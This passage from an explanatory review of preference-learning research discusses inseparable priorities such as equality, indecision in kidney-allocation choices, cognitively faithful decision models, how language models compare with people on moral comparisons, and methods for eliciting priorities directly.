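
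The Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models are *score-based*, meaning that a choice depends only on the difference between the two alternatives' scores. Flanigan and Si proved that such models are equivalent to the priority model with two restrictions. Both thresholds must be zero, which rules out indecision, and every priority must be *perfectly separable*, which means that the gap between two alternatives in one case is the same however the rule decides the other cases. Adding up the scores of all the decisions a rule makes gives a separable priority, because changing one decision changes only one term of the sum. Conversely, the weighted sum of several separable priorities gives each alternative a score.

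### How a concern for equality disappears

Suppose a rule must allocate two equally valuable goods between the respondent's relative and a stranger. The equality priority gives the rule a utility of 1 if each person gets one good and 0 if one person gets both. The family priority gives it a utility equal to the relative's share of the goods.

Suppose we now ask the respondent who should get the first good. If the second good will go to the stranger, equality favours the relative by 1. If the second will go to the relative, equality favours the stranger by 1. Two of the four possible rules fall on each side, so the evidence cancels exactly. Flanigan and Si call such a priority *perfectly inseparable*. By their Theorem 3.3, deleting it from the model can change only how noisy the respondent's answers seem. This holds for any way of summarising the evidence that treats all the possible rules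 alike.

Give equality a weight of 1 − ε and family a weight of ε. With ε = 0.1, the respondent cares nine times as much about equality as about family:

| Rule | Equality | Family | Total value | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One good each | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Both to the relative | 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| Both to the stranger | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 |

Only the family priority affects the answers, so they favour the relative for both goods. A learner that assumes separable priorities infers that the respondent cares only about family, and gives the relative everything. The regret is 0.85, close to the worst possible. The paper's main text gives the worst regret as 0.90, but the derivation in its appendix gives 0.95, which matches the table.

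Collecting more comparisons doesn't reveal how much weight a respondent puts on equality. Suppose the chance of choosing the relative is a logistic function of ten times the difference in evidence. The difference is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so this respondent chooses the relative 62% of the time. A respondent who cares only about family has a difference of 0.5, and would also choose the relative 62% of the time if the multiplier were one instead of ten. A million more answers would measure the 62% more precisely, but a learner still couldn't tell which of the two people gave them. Flanigan and Si proved that the weight on equality could be anything from 0 to just under 1, even if the learner knows in advance that the respondent may care about equality.

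Asking about both goods together would settle the matter, because the respondent values giving each person one good at 0.95 and giving the relative both at 0.10. Johnston and colleagues came closer to this with their comparisons of whole policies for critical care beds.

Exact cancellation occurs only when the set of rules is perfectly balanced and the respondent gives them all equal consideration. Real respondents may instead picture one background, such as a hospital that has long neglected a certain group, and choose the patient from that group. The learner would then record their concern for equality as a lasting preference for the group and continue to favour its members after the neglect had ended.

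Flanigan and Si give a related example in which the evidence doesn't quite cancel. Suppose the respondent cares only that person A gets 60% of the goods and person B 40%. The utility of a rule is minus the sum of the squared gaps between actual and target shares, which gives −0.02 for one good each, −0.32 for both to A and −0.72 for both to B. If the second good will go to B, giving the first to A is better by 0.70. If the second will go to A, giving the first to B is better by 0.30. On average, giving either good to A is better by 0.20. The respondent therefore tends to choose A both times, and the learner gives A everything, although an even split comes closest to the target.

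The regret in this example is 0.30. With targets of 51% and 49% it rises to 0.48, almost as bad as the 0.52 from giving everything to B. So a respondent who wants a nearly equal division gets one of the most unequal rules available. Unlike in the family example, the answers contain information about the priority, so a learner that knew the respondent cared about shares might interpret them correctly. When inseparable priorities combine with others, they can also produce choices that no set of scores fits, including rock–paper–scissors cycles. A researcher could easily mistake these choices for careless answers.

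### Letting people say that they can't decide

One participant in a kidney study chose a patient who would gain 10 years of life and had a dependent over a patient who would gain 20 years and had none, then added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." A forced choice records this answer the same way as one from someone who found the question easy.

In *Indecision Modeling* (2021), McElfresh and colleagues asked people which of two patients should get a kidney. One version forced a choice, and the other also let respondents flip a coin. The data cover 132 people who each judged 40 pairs of patients, according to *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026). Flanigan and Si report that people often chose the coin flip. McElfresh and colleagues explained indecision by how desirable the two patients seemed. Both may deserve the kidney, neither may, or they may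 be too similar to separate. Flanigan and Si instead attribute indecision to priorities that favour different patients.

Further evidence comes from interviews with 20 people, who each talked through three choices between kidney patients. In the transcripts, 18 people showed at least one sign of indecision, such as saying that a choice was hard, arguing back and forth, or expressing discomfort at having to choose. Eight did so in at least two of their three choices. These figures probably exaggerate how often people are undecided, because the signs included hedges such as "probably" and "I guess", which are common in speech, and the interviewers had selected the pairs to be difficult.

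Flanigan and Si then simulated how much harm forced answers could do. A simulated respondent compared candidates with five attributes and had a separable priority for each. The learner used a Bradley–Terry model and chose questions by expected information gain. When the respondent was conflicted or indifferent (both thresholds were 0.25), it answered by one of three habits. The table shows how much of the available utility the learned rule then lost, averaged over 40 sets of true weights.

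| Habit when undecided | Loss in an average decision | Loss in the worst possible decision |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follow the most important priority that favours either candidate | 1.1% | 17% |
| Choose the candidate most like oneself | 2.6% | 39% |

The small average losses are reassuring for a system that makes many minor decisions, but less so for a patient in one of the bad cases. The learned weights were also off by 14–24% of the largest possible error, so they would describe the respondent's values poorly even where the decisions are good.

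In a second set of simulations, respondents could report that they were undecided. These are the results with both thresholds at 0.4:

| | Forced choices | Undecided replies discarded | Undecided replies used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss after 25 questions | 1.2% | 1.8% | 0.03% |
| Error in the weights after 100 questions (maximum 2) | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.014 |

The learner that used forced choices learned more slowly than the one that used undecided replies, even though the respondents in the forced-choice column followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, as the learner assumed. A single "I can't decide" option worked almost as well as separate options for conflict and indifference. Discarding undecided replies worked worst, leaving an error of 0.62 in the weights with thresholds of 0.6. The discarded cases are not a random sample, so the remaining answers are unrepresentative. Forced choices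 did better than undecided replies only when the thresholds were so high that respondents were undecided about most pairs.

An undecided reply shows that the evidence is either weak or closely balanced, which rules out many possible weights. In the simulation, random error can turn a choice into a report of conflict, or the reverse, but it never affects indifference, which respondents report exactly when the evidence falls below the threshold. The learner therefore gets some error-free answers, like those from the oracles in the auction results, while every forced choice is noisy. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real people might say they can't decide just to avoid the effort of deciding, and that the benefit of allowing undecided replies may be smaller when the questions are random.

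### How people explain their choices

The transcripts came from *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, a study of how people reason about kidney patients. Ten of the 20 participants used thresholds or otherwise transformed an attribute before weighing it. Some considered only whether a patient had dependents, not how many. One explained that if a parent might die, "the suffering is enormous in both situations", whether there are one or two children. Others ignored waiting time until it approached five years, because the interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average.

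A weighted sum of attributes can't represent these rules. If each dependent has a fixed weight, the second has to count as much as the first. A weighted sum also can't represent interactions, such as two participants' view that dependents matter only when they are young. In hard cases, eight participants decided by a single attribute, though not always the same one. Four others gave each patient points for favourable attributes and compared the totals. Four participants changed their minds about an attribute as they talked. One first said that hours of work after the transplant shouldn't matter, then began to treat them as a sign of quality of life.

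People could also agree that an attribute mattered but disagree about why. Some took waiting time as a sign of how urgently a patient needed a kidney, some took it as a sign of how long the patient had suffered, and others thought it fair to serve people in order. These participants might make the same choices until they were shown a patient who had waited for years but was in no immediate danger. They also had different reasons for considering past drinking. Some thought it predicted whether the patient would take care of a new kidney, and others thought it made the patient partly to blame. Evidence that a patient had stopped drinking would address the first concern but not the second.

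Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, built a model that follows some of these steps. It first edits each attribute with a function h learned from the respondent's choices, and then compares the edited totals:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(h₁(A) + … + h_d(A) − h₁(B) − … − h_d(B))

Here σ is an S-shaped function such as the logistic, and d is the number of attributes. If σ is the logistic and h is a straight line for every attribute, the model is ordinary logistic regression. If h jumps between no dependents and one dependent and stays flat afterwards, the model has learned the none-or-any rule. The editing function h for one attribute can also depend on the value of another.

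On the real choices that Boerstler and colleagues collected, the model predicted 90% of held-out answers in both studies, while logistic regression predicted 90% in one and 89% in the other. The model's advantage is mainly in what its fitted curves show. For one participant, they suggested that having any dependents mattered far more than how many, and that years of life gained mattered only for patients without dependents. Nobody asked this participant whether that was how they had decided. Cousins and colleagues confirmed that the method recovers the right rules, but only for simulated respondents whose rules they had written themselves. The model also still relies on scores, so it cannot represent conflict or a priority such as equality across cases.

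### Language models that rarely hesitate

If a language model answers comparisons on someone's behalf, as in the course allocation study, it may remove indecision that the person would have expressed. Dickerson and colleagues gave nine language models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, kidney choices from earlier human studies. In one set of 14 pairs, people picked the less popular patient 17% of the time, while the models with reported figures did so between 0.2% and 6% of the time. This comparison is not entirely fair, because the human figure includes disagreement between people, while each model's figure comes from asking that model repeatedly.

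The results on indecision are harder to dismiss. When people and models could flip a coin instead of choosing a patient, the models did so much less often. They also rarely declined to choose when the researchers replaced the coin with replies such as "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information". The models mostly agreed with people when one patient was better in every respect, but many gave drinking habits more weight than age, whereas people gave age the most weight. When people disagreed about a pair, most models often favoured the patient the majority had rejected.

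Dickerson and colleagues then trained four smaller open models on 30 answers from each of McElfresh and colleagues' 132 respondents, and tested them on ten more from each. The best model's accuracy rose from 58% to 77% on forced choices and from 45% to 66% when a coin flip was allowed. After training, the models did flip coins, but more than 60% of those flips were in cases where the person had made a choice, and the models missed over 75% of the cases where the person was undecided. A small neural network trained only on these answers reached about the same overall accuracy as the best language model, so indecision may be hard to predict from three attributes. A hospital could not rely on such a model to identify the cases that need more thought.

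### Whether choices are the right thing to learn

Some critics object to learning values from choices at all, however good the model. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that a preference ordering records what someone chose but not why. If someone puts a career ahead of relationships, the ordering is the same whether the cause is ambition or pressure from others. A preference ordering also makes a moral disagreement look like a difference in taste. One group may rank free speech above content moderation because open debate helps people find the truth, while another ranks content moderation higher to protect human dignity. The groups could debate these reasons, but the rankings don't record them.

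Economists have tried to correct preferences by excluding choices made under addiction or adjusting for biases. Edelman and colleagues reply that someone must first decide what counts as a distortion, which requires a view about values that can't be derived from the preferences. Similarly, they argue that a researcher choosing questions to find out whether someone values integrity has to know which trade-offs would test it, such as whether to tell the truth when a lie would be kinder.

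In defence of relying on choices, a researcher can test a model of people's choices against new ones, while the reasons people state may not be the ones that guide their actions. Flanigan and Si cite psychologists who hold that people often judge by quick intuition and supply reasons afterwards. In the interview study, participants' general descriptions of their strategies usually did not fully explain how they had decided. Some described the policy they would recommend instead of what they had done. The reasons they gave for particular choices were more informative. Lee and colleagues' food donation study also supports relying on choices, since models fitted to people's comparisons predicted new answers better than the rules those people had written.

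But predicting a choice doesn't justify it. A model could predict a prejudiced person's choices almost perfectly and still be a bad way to allocate kidneys. The respondent in the food study who put principles first didn't see a mismatch between his written rule and his choices as a reason to give up the rule.

Edelman and colleagues also criticise written values. People may answer with slogans when asked for their values, and an instruction such as "be helpful" doesn't settle whether an assistant should give a student the answers to a take-home exam. Stated reasons become more useful when a system tests them against cases. If a respondent says that waiting time matters because it shows urgency, the system can ask about a patient who has waited for years but is stable. The answer may confirm the reason or lead the respondent to revise it.

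### Asking for priorities directly

Flanigan and Si propose a method called *priority-aware learning*. People first describe in their own words how a rule should and shouldn't behave, and the system translates each priority they describe into a utility function. They then compare pairs of options and give reasons for their answers. The system uses the answers, including undecided ones, to estimate each priority's weight. If a reason reveals a new priority, the system adds it and reinterprets all the earlier answers. Once the system has the priorities, each answer limits the possible weights in a simple way, so the system can use standard methods of adaptive questioning.

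Translating a person's statement into a utility function can introduce errors. "Save as many people as possible" could mean that a rule is better the more often it spares the larger group, or that it must always do so. A rule that spares the larger group in 99% of cases scores 0.99 on the first reading and 0 on the second. The respondent may not know which reading is right. Flanigan and Si suggest that the system keep several possible readings and ask more questions when the difference would affect a decision.

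Priority-aware learning alone would not solve the example of the relative and the stranger. The respondent could say that equality matters, but the system still could not learn how much it matters compared with family from comparisons about one good at a time. The system would also need to ask about whole rules.

Flanigan and Si have not tried the method with people, and say that empirical research is needed to work out how to elicit priorities. Their simulations don't test the method either, because the learner knew all the priorities from the start and every priority was separable. Edelman and colleagues describe a related method, Moral Graph Elicitation, that researchers have used with participants. A language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It asks what they would pay attention to in choosing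 a reply, so a participant might name kindness or support instead of a position on abortion. Even so, Edelman and colleagues call structured models of values "still mostly theoretical", with few working examples.
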